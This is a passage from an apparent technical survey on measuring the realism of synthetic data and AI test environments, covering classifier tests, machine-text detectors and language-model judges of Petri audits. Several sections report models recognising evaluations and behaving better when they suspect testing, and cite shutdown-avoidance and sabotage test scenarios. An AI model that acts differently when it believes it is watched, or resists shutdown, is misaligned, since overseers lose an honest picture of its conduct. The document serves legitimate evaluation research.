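Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, scores each ticket by adding a fixed number of points if it is urgent and another fixed number if it is slow. Both tables have the same share of urgent tickets and the same share of slow ones, so neither feature alone helps tell the tables apart. The fitted points are therefore about zero, and the classifier does no better than chance. A decision tree can test whether a ticket is both urgent and slow, or both routine and fast. Half of the shuffled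 tickets have one of these combinations and none of the original tickets do, so the tree is right 75% of the time, the best possible result here.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, ran this kind of test on public datasets by drawing each column's values independently, which destroys all relations between columns. On four datasets, the resulting data scored between 0.978 and 0.998 on a common detection score based on logistic regression, where 1 means that the classifier is guessing. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, separated the same data from real data with an AUC between 0.956 and 0.995. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random synthetic item a higher "synthetic" score than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Comparing real data with real data gave an AUC of 0.503 to 0.508. Zhang credits Hudovernik and colleagues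 (2024) and Scassola and colleagues (2026) with discovering this weakness in the logistic regression score.

Logistic regression is still widely used to separate real from synthetic data. *ClavaDDPM* (2024), which generates sets of linked tables, uses it for its two-sample test. A good score on such a test mainly shows that the individual columns look right.

Zhang also used shuffling to find out what a classifier relies on. On a standard census dataset, boosted trees separated a recent generator's output from real data with an AUC of 0.607. When Zhang shuffled every column in both datasets and retrained the trees, the AUC fell by 0.050. That drop reflects errors in how the columns relate to each other, while the rest of the AUC above chance reflects errors within single columns. An evaluator could do the same with the metadata of a company corpus, such as sender role, time of day, number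 of recipients and time to reply. Boosted trees can also help when there is no real data. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare generated records with shuffled copies of the same records.

Text classifiers have a similar weakness if they only count words. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared several classifiers on passages of about 192 tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On text from one version of the generator, logistic regression on word counts was right 60% of the time, while BERT, a pretrained language model that takes word order into account, was right 81% of the time. These accuracies imply distances of at least 0.20 and 0.62, respectively, for the same text.

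A classifier that reads one message at a time will also miss contradictions between messages, however powerful it is. To detect them, the evaluator has to classify whole threads or mailboxes, which are far fewer than messages. The Enron corpus has only about 150 mailboxes. If half of these go into the held-out set along with 75 synthetic ones, the standard error of the accuracy is about 4 points, so accuracy must reach roughly 57% to be significantly above chance.

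### Differences unrelated to realism

High classifier accuracy does not always mean that a corpus is unrealistic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether a small neural network could separate conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. All of the papers were real, but with about 200 held-out papers, the test found a significant difference in every trial. When both samples came from the Bayesian papers, it found one in only 0.2% of trials. A difference in topic was enough to separate real papers, so a classifier can also separate real from synthetic emails by topic rather than realism, as human raters can.

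Length can also distinguish synthetic text from real text. *Beyond checkmate* (2025) compares Enron emails with versions written by language models. The real emails average about 173 words and the generated ones about 145, so a classifier could beat chance using length alone.

Typography is less visible but just as useful to a classifier. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) compared abstracts of scientific papers with rewrites by language models. The human abstracts had passed through a database that used straight quotation marks and plain hyphens, while the models produced curved quotation marks and long dashes. Nakajima and Mizuno converted both sets to the same plain characters, which changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts. They also deleted openings such as "Here is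 a rewritten version:" from the rewrites.

Fixed blocks of text, such as signatures and legal footers, may have the same effect. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), detectors' false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the writing. A company's standard footer or the layout of its automatic notifications could also trigger false alarms in a mail corpus.

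Removing such differences can hide real defects:

| Difference | Way to remove it | Defect this may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Pair real and synthetic items of similar length | The generator writes too few one-line replies |
| Signatures and footers | Replace them with the same placeholder in both corpora | Job titles do not match the senders |
| Encoding and typography | Convert both corpora to the same characters | The synthetic text is unnaturally tidy |
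| Topic | Pair items with similar subjects | The corpus has no junk mail or private chatter |
| Date | Shift both corpora to the same period | People write at implausible hours |

An evaluator can reduce this problem by running the test before and after each change and reporting both results. Training a classifier on the suspected feature alone also helps. If a classifier given only the length of each message reaches 64% and one given the full text reaches 65%, nearly all of the detectable difference could be due to length. The evaluator then has to decide whether length matters for the purpose of the corpus. Messages that are slightly too short might be acceptable for testing email search, but not for testing whether an agent can find a brief approval among long discussions.

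An evaluator can check whether a classifier depends on dates by changing them and seeing whether its answers change. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. At most four of the strongest models' verdicts changed on either of the study's two questions, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt.

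Evaluators should also clean both corpora in the same way. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) reduced one Enron employee's sent mail from 3,462 files to 369 by selecting and cleaning the text he had written himself. If evaluators did this only to the real mail, they would be comparing the synthetic mailbox with an unusual tenth of a real one. They should also report how much the cleaning removes from each corpus, because a large difference may itself be a sign that the synthetic mail is unrealistic.

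### Splitting by thread and author

The two-sample test assumes that the held-out items are independent of the training items. Emails usually aren't, because replies quote earlier messages. If the evaluator splits messages at random, an email may end up in the training set and a reply quoting it in the held-out set. The classifier can then label the reply correctly by recognizing the quoted text, and its accuracy overstates how well it would do on new threads. Bulk mail causes the same problem when near-identical copies end up in both sets.

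The solution is to put related items on the same side of the split. Nakajima and Mizuno kept each human abstract with all its rewrites. To test how useful its data are, *ClavaDDPM* similarly divides records in linked tables by the links between them. For a company corpus, whole threads should stay together.

Splitting by thread may not be enough, since a classifier can also learn to recognize authors. If it has learned that messages signed by a certain trader are real, it will label that trader's other messages correctly without detecting anything artificial about the synthetic ones. An evaluator can hold out all messages by certain authors, but threads with several participants then connect the training and test sets. To avoid this, the evaluator can divide the authors into two groups and drop threads that include people from both. This discards many of the conversations between departments,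 so the evaluator should check that the remaining threads are still typical.

Even this split leaves the company's name, projects and habits on both sides. With one real and one synthetic company, the evaluator can't tell whether the classifier has learned to recognize synthetic mail or just these two companies. The real-versus-real baseline helps here. If a classifier separates Enron from Avocado as easily as it separates Enron from the synthetic company, ordinary differences between companies could entirely explain its success.

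Related items make the result less certain, as repeated judgments by the same rater do. Suppose the 400 held-out emails in the earlier example come from 100 threads of four messages each, and the correlation between correct answers within a thread is 0.2. The 400 emails then carry about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the 56% accuracy is only 1.9 standard errors above chance instead of 2.4. In a permutation test, the evaluator should shuffle the labels of whole threads rather than single messages.

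### Text that fools people but not classifiers

People and classifiers use different cues to detect synthetic text, and a change that makes the text more convincing to people can make it easier for a classifier to detect. Ippolito and colleagues studied this with GPT-2. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then selecting one. If it samples from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it sometimes selects a very unlikely one, and the text becomes odd or contradictory. Two remedies at the time were top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling, which allows only the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

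The researchers trained a separate BERT classifier for each method on about 250,000 generated passages and as many from web pages. They also asked university students to judge passages after going through ten examples together. The table gives accuracy on the longest passages, which the generator started from a single real word.

| How GPT-2 chose its words | Students | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
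| Top-k, with k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, with 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| All tokens allowed | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Sampling only from likely words removes the strange phrases that people notice, but it also makes common words too frequent. Top-k sampling put up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while in human text the same share was spread over at least 1,100 different tokens.

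The classifiers did not transfer well between sampling methods. The one trained on top-k text was right 57% of the time on nucleus text and 44% of the time on text sampled from the full set of tokens, which is worse than guessing. Longer passages were generally easier to classify. With nucleus sampling and no starting word, accuracy rose from about 55% on the shortest passages to 81% on the longest. These figures are specific to GPT-2, but anyone who adjusts a generator until people like the result runs the same risk.

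Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, combine human judgment and a classifier in a single score called HUSE. The best discriminator needs only a sentence's probability in real text and its probability under the generator. It labels the sentence real if the first probability is larger and synthetic otherwise. The generator can supply the second probability, but the first is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by asking people how typical the sentence is. In a test on Reddit comments, the average rating correlated strongly with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred (r = 0.92).

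The procedure uses 100 real and 100 generated sentences:

1. Twenty crowd workers rate how typical each sentence is, and the evaluator averages their ratings.
2. The evaluator computes the logarithm of each sentence's probability under the generator and divides it by the sentence's length.
3. Each sentence becomes a point on a chart with these two values as its coordinates, scaled so that both have the same spread.
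4. A simple classifier labels each point according to whether most of its 16 nearest neighbors are real or generated, leaving out the point itself.
5. HUSE is twice the share of points that the classifier gets wrong.

A HUSE of 1 means the classifier is guessing, and 0 means it makes no mistakes. Since HUSE is twice the error rate, 1 − HUSE estimates a lower bound on the total variation distance. Running the same classifier on the human ratings alone gives a second score, HUSE-Q, which measures quality. If HUSE is much lower than HUSE-Q, adding the generator's probabilities helps the classifier separate real from synthetic text. The researchers attribute this gap to a lack of diversity and define a third score, HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, where 1 means no lack of diversity.

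In one experiment, a model wrote headlines for news stories. The researchers lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely words, from 1.0 to 0.7. The headlines then looked much more typical to people, and HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.92, so a classifier that used only the ratings was right 54% of the time. But HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26, so the classifier that used both numbers was right 87% of the time. HUSE-D fell from 0.95 to 0.34. The same temperature change in a chat model raised HUSE-Q from 0.56 to 0.92 and lowered HUSE from 0.56 to 0.49.

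Human raters missed this because every generated headline looked fine, and they could not know which headlines the model would never write. For a story about an American football team that had dismissed its president, a human editor wrote that the team had shaken up its "front office". People found the headline typical, but the model assigned it an extremely low probability because it almost never used that phrase. In a company corpus, the equivalent might be a set of plausible emails in which nobody uses an in-house nickname or answers with a single word.

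HUSE is hard to apply to a whole synthetic company. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on single sentences, and even that took about 4,000 ratings for each version of a generator. HUSE also requires the probability that the generator would have produced a given real message. That probability is impractical to compute for a real email when a pipeline invents a company, creates events and then writes documents about them. An evaluator could still apply HUSE to the last step alone, using a real request as the prompt and comparing the generated reply with the real one.

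### Detectors of current machine-written text

An evaluator can also use a general-purpose detector already trained on large amounts of human and machine writing. Such detectors use many signals, including the order in which predictable and surprising words occur. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) found that model-written text tends to return to a highly predictable word right after a surprising one.

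The best detectors separate most current machine writing from human writing. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, on public collections of essays, reviews, news, fiction, and web and academic text. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones, which implies a distance of about 0.97 or more for those documents. Some recent language models did about as well when prompted to judge the text. One author works for Pangram's maker, but other researchers have obtained similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero correctly labeled 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

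The evidence on business text is thinner:

- **Emails:** In *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), Pangram had an AUC of 1.000 on emails, and the paper's own detector had 0.998. Some other detectors scored nearly as high on the same emails, but several did much worse, and the lowest AUC was 0.492, which is no better than guessing.
- **Finance and government:** Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, trained a detector on eight kinds of text and report an average AUC above 0.99. With false alarms limited to about 1%, it caught 99% of the machine-written government text but only 83% of the finance text, the lowest share of the eight. The human finance texts were Reddit discussions, questions and answers, and Bloomberg articles, not company records.
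- **Analyst reports:** *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024, and it found machine-written content in 105 of them (0.3%). Even if all of these were false alarms, the rate would be low. The result does not show how many machine-written reports the detector would catch.

None of these studies compares real company mail, chats and tickets with a synthetic corpus made to imitate them, so applying their results to such a corpus is an extrapolation. Some kinds of synthetic document may also be easier to detect than others. In Chinese text, *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) found that detectors separated human and machine writing best in law and less well in literature and news. Synthetic contracts might therefore be easier to detect than synthetic chat messages, which are also much shorter.

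Detectors can also fail suddenly when a new model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers to detect the rewrites and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained on rewrites by the same version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These two models differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors.

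Low classifier accuracy can be misleading, as the Muse-Glimmer result shows. The classifier trained on Meta's older models implies a distance of at least 0.03 between the human abstracts and Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, so an evaluator might conclude that they are almost indistinguishable. But the classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites detected 97.4% of them, which implies a distance of at least 0.96. Pangram 3.3.2, an older version of the commercial detector, missed 80% of the rewrites while flagging only one of 5,000 human abstracts. This task was harder than the one in Desai and colleagues because the models were rewriting short human texts instead of composing longer ones.

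Unlike a journal editor or a teacher, the builder of a synthetic corpus knows which model wrote the text and can generate as much of it as a classifier needs for training. A classifier trained on the corpus should therefore be the main test, with a general-purpose detector as a second check. If the builder changes models, the evaluator should retrain the classifier.

Detecting machine-written text is slightly different from testing realism. Employees of a real company in 2026 may draft some of their emails with language models, so a realistic corpus set in that year should contain some machine-written text. An evaluator who compared it with the Enron emails, which predate language models, would count all such text as a defect. With a recent reference corpus, the evaluator can run the detector on both corpora and check whether it flags a similar share of each, and whether the flagged messages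 come from the same kinds of sender and serve the same purposes.

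## Language models as judges of realism

An evaluator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to classify an item as real or synthetic. This requires no labeled training examples, and the model's output can include reasons for the classification, which help the builder find specific signs that an item is synthetic.

In tests of AI agents, the most relevant judge of realism is the model under test, because the test depends on what the agent itself detects. An implausible account number can spoil the test if the agent detects it, even if every human rater misses it. Flaws that only a trained classifier can detect, such as a slight excess of common words, do little harm if the agent doesn't react to them. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore used a second copy of the model under test as the judge in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

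A model can recognize that its surroundings are artificial without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) calls the first simulation awareness and the second evaluation awareness, and warns that they can bias a test in opposite directions. The test overestimates misconduct if a model does things to a server it believes is simulated that it would not do to a real one, but underestimates misconduct if the model behaves better than usual because it suspects a test. In the majority of their runs, most of the models in that study considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, and they often treated a service as real at one point in their reasoning and as simulated at another.

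The evidence on language-model judges comes from transcripts of agents and chatbots, not from mailboxes or document stores. A transcript contains the model's instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of any tools it used. Most of the synthetic transcripts came from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. In a Petri audit, a model called the auditor sets up a situation, writes the user's messages and invents the tool results, while the model under test responds.

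### Three measures of suspicion

The simplest measure is how often a model remarks, without being asked, that it may be in a test. The evaluator runs the model and has a second model search its reasoning and answers for such remarks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports them in 36.3% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1% with a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, when both models reasoned before answering. The count included tentative remarks, after which the models often carried on as if the situation were real.

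Evaluators who rely on a model's remarks can miss a lot of suspicion, because the model may suspect a test without mentioning it. They may also be unable to read the model's reasoning. GPT-5 voiced no suspicion in the institute's tests, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

The model that searches transcripts for signs of evaluation awareness also makes mistakes. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person rate 65 transcripts for these signs and compared the ratings with those of several models. The average score of two recent models, each rating only this feature, correlated at 0.80 with the person's ratings. An older model, GPT-5.4, reached only 0.16 when it scored 40 features at once.

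The second measure is a realism score for a single transcript. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked a judge to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly a real user with a genuine task). Souly and colleagues loaded each transcript into a model's context, as if the model had just taken part in the conversation, and asked the model whether the conversation had been an evaluation.

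The judge should score real transcripts as well as synthetic ones, as human raters should. In Kissane and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.5 gave mostly very high or very low scores and sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. Sood (2026) adds in *From Scores to Signs* that small differences between a judge's scores mean little, and that the scale can shift between prompts and subjects.

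The third measure is the realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown one synthetic and one real transcript picks the synthetic one as more realistic. Unlike an agent at work, the judge starts from the premise that one transcript is synthetic, looks for signs of that, and has a real transcript for comparison. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to tell transcripts apart when asked as closer to an upper bound.

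GPT-5.5 rarely remarked on being tested during ordinary audits, but when it judged pairs of transcripts, it picked out the synthetic one about 99% of the time. We don't know how often it suspected a test during the audits without saying so.

### Computing the realism win rate

With the reversal of order that Ahlqvist and colleagues use, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect real transcripts that resemble the synthetic ones in subject and length.
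2. Pair a synthetic transcript with a real one and tell the judge that one comes from a test and the other from a real user.
3. Ask the judge to rank the two by realism.
4. Show the same pair again in the opposite order.
5. Repeat with the other real transcripts, and compute the share of comparisons that the synthetic transcript wins.

The evaluator then averages this share over all synthetic transcripts. A result of 50% is parity, and 0% means the judge identified the synthetic transcript every time.

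A win rate W below 50% also implies a minimum total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic transcripts. Two distributions at distance TV overlap by 1 − TV, so in a random pair both items come from the overlap with probability (1 − TV)². In those cases even the best judge can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. Since W is the judge's error rate, it can't be lower than (1 − TV)²/2, and therefore

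TV ≥ 1 − √(2W).

For a win rate above 50%, 1 − W takes the place of W. At exactly 50% the bound is 0.

Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to test whether real material makes Petri audits more realistic. They gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and codebases. They ran 50 audits based on five debugging scenarios and had Sonnet 4.5 compare each audit with 25 of the first author's coding sessions. The average win rate rose from 4.6% without the library to 32.8% with it. These win rates imply that the minimum distance fell from 0.70 to 0.19.

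The judge's reasoning helps explain the improvement. With the library, Sonnet 4.5 was much less likely to cite a transcript as "too clean", but slightly more likely to cite tool results that contradicted each other. The researchers think the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the richer environments. Someone building a company corpus might face the same trade-off, since adding a real contract or policy introduces dozens of names and dates that the synthetic documents must not contradict.

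The 32.8% figure is specific to this setup. All 25 real sessions came from one person, and the library included codebases chosen to suit the scenarios, although less relevant codebases worked almost as well.

### Order effects and conflicting scores

The order of the two transcripts can change the win rate by more than the real material did in Kissane and colleagues' work. Menon paired ten Petri audits with ten real conversations and showed each pair in both orders, three times each. Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to choose the synthetic transcript when it came second, and Opus 4.5 was 7 to 9 points more likely. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 described a transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

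Sonnet 4.5 was also the main judge in Kissane and colleagues' study, and Menon found a similar order effect with audits made using that study's method. A study that always put the synthetic transcript second could therefore report a much higher win rate than one that always put it first.

Showing each pair in both orders removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't remove the errors that position bias causes. Suppose a judge chooses the second transcript regardless of content in 8% of comparisons and is right in the rest. The synthetic transcript then wins 8% of the time when it comes second and never when it comes first, for an average of 4%. Position bias of this kind could account for most of the 4.4% and 7% win rates that Menon measured with Opus 4.5.

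Menon also had the same judges score each transcript on its own from 0 to 10. No synthetic transcript had a higher average score than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. But in balanced pairs, Sonnet 4.5 chose the synthetic transcript 28% to 45% of the time. Menon averaged three scores per transcript, which reduces some of the random variation in scoring. That can't explain the gap, because a majority vote of three independent judgments would lower a 45% win rate only to about 43%.

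It is unclear which of the two measures is better. Single scores separated real from synthetic perfectly in Menon's test, but misclassified some real sessions as synthetic in Kissane and colleagues' test. The results may differ partly because the tests used different kinds of real transcripts. Menon used long technical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, while Kissane and colleagues used coding sessions and WildChat conversations about harmful or distressing subjects.

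Win rates don't always give a consistent ranking. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared ordinary Petri audits with audits that ran the model inside real coding software. Averaged over five setups, the ordinary audits had a slightly higher win rate against real sessions (15.8% versus 13.6%). But when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it preferred those with the real software 59.2% of the time. A builder choosing between two versions of a corpus should therefore compare each with real records, because the version that wins a direct comparison may be no closer to them.

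Presentation can also affect a model's judgments. In the same study, moving the system prompt and tool definitions ahead of the conversation in the file changed the win rates, but the same kind of audit still did better.

Menon recommends balancing the order within each pair and using the win rate as only one of several measures. An evaluator should report the result for each position, because a large gap between the two is a sign of an unreliable judge even if the average looks reasonable. Using at least two judge models also helps, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave very different results for the same pairs.

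Sood proposes calibrating a cheap judge on a small sample that a trusted source has labeled. His method compares the quality of two systems when the right answer is unknown. In a realism test, the evaluator already knows which transcript is synthetic, so calibration would mainly help predict the answers of a more expensive judge, such as a panel of experts.

### Implausible tasks and unrealistic surroundings

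A judge can recognize a test from its surroundings or from the task itself, which Souly and colleagues call environment-driven and task-driven awareness. An invented tool result that looks fake is an environmental sign. A sudden chance for an assistant to sabotage a safety project is a sign in the task, even if every file in the project is genuine. A corpus builder can correct environmental signs, but signs in the task depend on what the tester wants to study.

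Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that some suspicious features must stay because the test depends on them. The update rewrote many scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness, measured by unprompted remarks, by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

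Adding real material did little to improve one scenario that Kissane and colleagues tested, in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has an opportunity to prevent this. The win rate was near 0% even when the auditor had the library of real material. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

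To see how the judge treats real but unusual situations, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other. It rated conversations with harmful user requests as the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions as the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A low win rate can therefore mean that the judge associates harm with testing, even if nothing else looks artificial.

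The same problem would arise with a mailbox in which executives cover up a fraud. If the evaluator compares it with ordinary real mail, the judge may reject it because of the fraud, and might reject genuine emails about a fraud for the same reason. To check for this, the evaluator can pair real messages about misconduct with ordinary real messages and measure how often the judge rates the misconduct messages as more realistic. The evaluator can then use that rate instead of 50% as the benchmark for the synthetic messages.

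Another solution is to give the real and synthetic versions the same task. Souly and colleagues took logs of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model summarize the task in each. They then gave those tasks to models in a simulated environment that closely imitated Claude Code's instructions and tools. They showed judges a real session and a simulated one in random order and asked which came from an evaluation.

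Most of the models tested did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a win rate of 38%. All of the models rated the institute's sabotage scenarios, which used the same environment, as more like tests than the real sessions, often because the situations were unusually sensitive or had high stakes. The near-chance result therefore applies to ordinary coding tasks in simulated surroundings, not to the tests of conduct the institute built the environment for.

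Later models also did better on ordinary tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from the first message of 50 real coding sessions and paired each simulation with the session it came from. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each identified the real session more than 80% of the time, even against the best single method for improving realism. The simulated environment and the real sessions differed from those in the earlier study, so more capable judges may not fully explain the improvement. Evaluators should still repeat the test when a new model is released.

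Matching by task also seems to make the comparison stricter. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the same simulations with all 50 real sessions, instead of only the matching one, the best win rates were 33% with Sonnet 4.6 and 29% with Opus 4.8. When the task is the same, a judge can compare how the same request unfolds in each version. Win rates against matched items should therefore not be compared with win rates against a general collection.

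### Revising a simulation until it convinces the judge

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used the judge to improve the simulation as it ran. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the model under test explains how to make the draft look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the model picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts at every step, each draft went through two rounds of revision, and a knockout tournament selected one of the four winning versions.

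The researchers applied this to 149 scenarios with four models. Each model judged its own audits against 40 real transcripts, half from WildChat and half from coding sessions. The minimum distances in the table follow from the formula above and ignore sampling error.

| Model under test | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, revised audits | Minimum distance, ordinary | Minimum distance, revised |
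|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The win rate rose for every model, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the revised audits more than 90% of the time.

Many revisions moved the audit away from the intended scenario, because the easiest way to make a strange situation look realistic is to make it less strange. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and less for the other models. With Sonnet 4.6 and 16 rounds of revision, the win rate rose from 9% to 34% while adherence fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Win rates also rose in scenarios where adherence stayed about the same, so this drift does not explain all of the improvement. A builder who revises synthetic emails about a fraud until a judge accepts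 them should check that the emails still contain the fraud.

Another risk is that the revisions improve only one judge's scores, since copies of the same model act as critic and judge. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. The revised audits still did better than the ordinary ones, although the size of the gain changed.

Selecting the best of several simulations can also exaggerate realism. In another experiment, the auditor made several attempts at each scenario, and the researchers kept the one with the highest win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected attempts won 25.8% of the comparisons used to select them, but only 17.6% of comparisons with other real transcripts. An ordinary audit won 8.9%, so about half of the apparent gain disappeared in the new comparisons. A builder who generates ten corpora and keeps the most convincing one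 should set aside some real records for the final test.

A win rate can also be too high. In an earlier version of the experiment, with Haiku 4.5 as both the model under test and the judge, the win rate rose from 66% to 83%. The model judged the audits to be real more often than it did the real transcripts, perhaps because some of the real ones involved harmful requests or unusual situations. The increase helps a tester who only wants to avoid suspicion, but it moved the revised audits further from parity, and the minimum distance rose from 0.18 to 0.42.

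### Continuing a real session

An auditor has less to invent if it starts from a real session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took coding sessions from a public dataset and had a model choose a natural point to cut each one. An auditor then wrote the next user messages and tool results for up to three more exchanges, steering the session toward a situation of interest.

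The judge compared these continuations with 30 other real sessions. Ten of the 30 contained misbehavior by an agent, so misbehavior alone would not give a continuation away. The researchers also measured how often the original sessions won against the same 30, which provides a real-versus-real baseline:

| Transcripts compared with the 30 real sessions | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original real sessions | 43% |
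| Continuations of those sessions | 42% |
| Petri audits written from scratch | 29% |

The other two figures are better compared with the baseline than with 50%. The continuations fell 8 points short of 50%, but the real sessions fell short by almost as much. The average difference between a continuation and its original was −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to +1.5. Cutting the transcripts to equal length made little difference (44% to 45%).

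Unprompted remarks about possibly being in a test were also about as rare as in real use. A scan found them in five of the 900 continuations, compared with one of 100 real sessions. One model flagged an invented file identifier as looking like a "fake mocked value", a kind of flaw that also occurs in synthetic business records.

This is good evidence that a short continuation can preserve the realism of a real session, but it is weaker evidence about synthetic text. The judge also read the real beginning of each session, which may have made up much of the transcript. The 90 continuations in the win-rate test came from only ten sessions. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also written the auditor's part. None of the three models under test served as a judge, so it is unknown whether they could have told the continuations from real sessions.

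A corpus builder who has permission to use a real mailbox could apply the same idea by adding a few synthetic threads to it.

### From transcripts to mailboxes and document stores

The win-rate procedure would also work for a synthetic mailbox or document store, but several things would change.

The judge's instructions would have to change, because Kissane and colleagues asked the judge which transcript comes from a test of an assistant, and a mailbox may not contain an assistant. It would be better to ask which of two sets of records comes from a real organization. This measures whether the records look artificial, but the evaluator would still need to run an agent on them to find out whether the agent suspects a test.

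The reported gains may not carry over to mailboxes either, because much of the material that Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor was system prompts and tool definitions, which a mailbox doesn't contain. Instructions and tools can also reveal a test, so an evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the records would have to change only the records and keep the agent, tools and request the same.

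A mailbox may be unrealistic even if each message in it is convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve the simulated user's messages in Petri by giving the auditor access to a model that wrote messages from short descriptions. The model had seen many real user messages paired with such descriptions. The win rate of the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity, but the win rate of whole transcripts did not improve. The judge cited unrealistic user behavior less often (in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%), but it still cited the harmful subject matter and conversations that developed too neatly. The equivalent in a mailbox might be natural-sounding emails in which every project proceeds in an orderly way from proposal to approval.

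Size is another obstacle, because a store of hundreds of thousands of documents is far too large to show to a judge all at once. Even single mailboxes are long. Klimt and Yang's cleaned version of the Enron emails has about 1,300 messages per user. At roughly 170 words per message, one mailbox is around 300,000 tokens and two are around 600,000. Ahlqvist and colleagues left out real sessions of more than 70,000 tokens when selecting their reference set.

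The evaluator therefore has to choose what the judge sees. As with human raters, the sample could be single messages or a week of one person's mail. A language model can also use search tools to explore each corpus, though the result would depend on how well it searches. For an agent test, the most relevant sample may be the documents the agent opened, because a flaw in a document it never read could not have affected its behavior.

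Showing the judge one synthetic mailbox among many real ones would not solve the problem. Kissane and colleagues tried this design with transcripts and abandoned it, partly because of the length and partly because the judge looked for whichever transcript differed from the rest. In one set of comparisons, the judge picked out the synthetic transcripts by their length, since most of the real conversations were short. Similarly, if all the real mailboxes came from Enron, a judge could pick out a mailbox from any other company, even a genuine one.

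An evaluator using Enron as the reference can check for memorized emails by asking the judge to name the source of each real email, then recomputing the win rate without those it identifies. This check misses memorized emails that the judge does not identify, so the Avocado collection is a safer choice.

Pairs matched by content would be especially useful for company records. The evaluator could have a model summarize a real thread, generate a synthetic thread from the summary, and ask the judge which of the two is real. Because both threads cover the same subject, differences in writing, timing and quoted replies are easier to see. This method does not test whether the generator would invent a realistic mix of threads, since the real mailbox supplies the topics.

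## Statistical comparison with a real corpus

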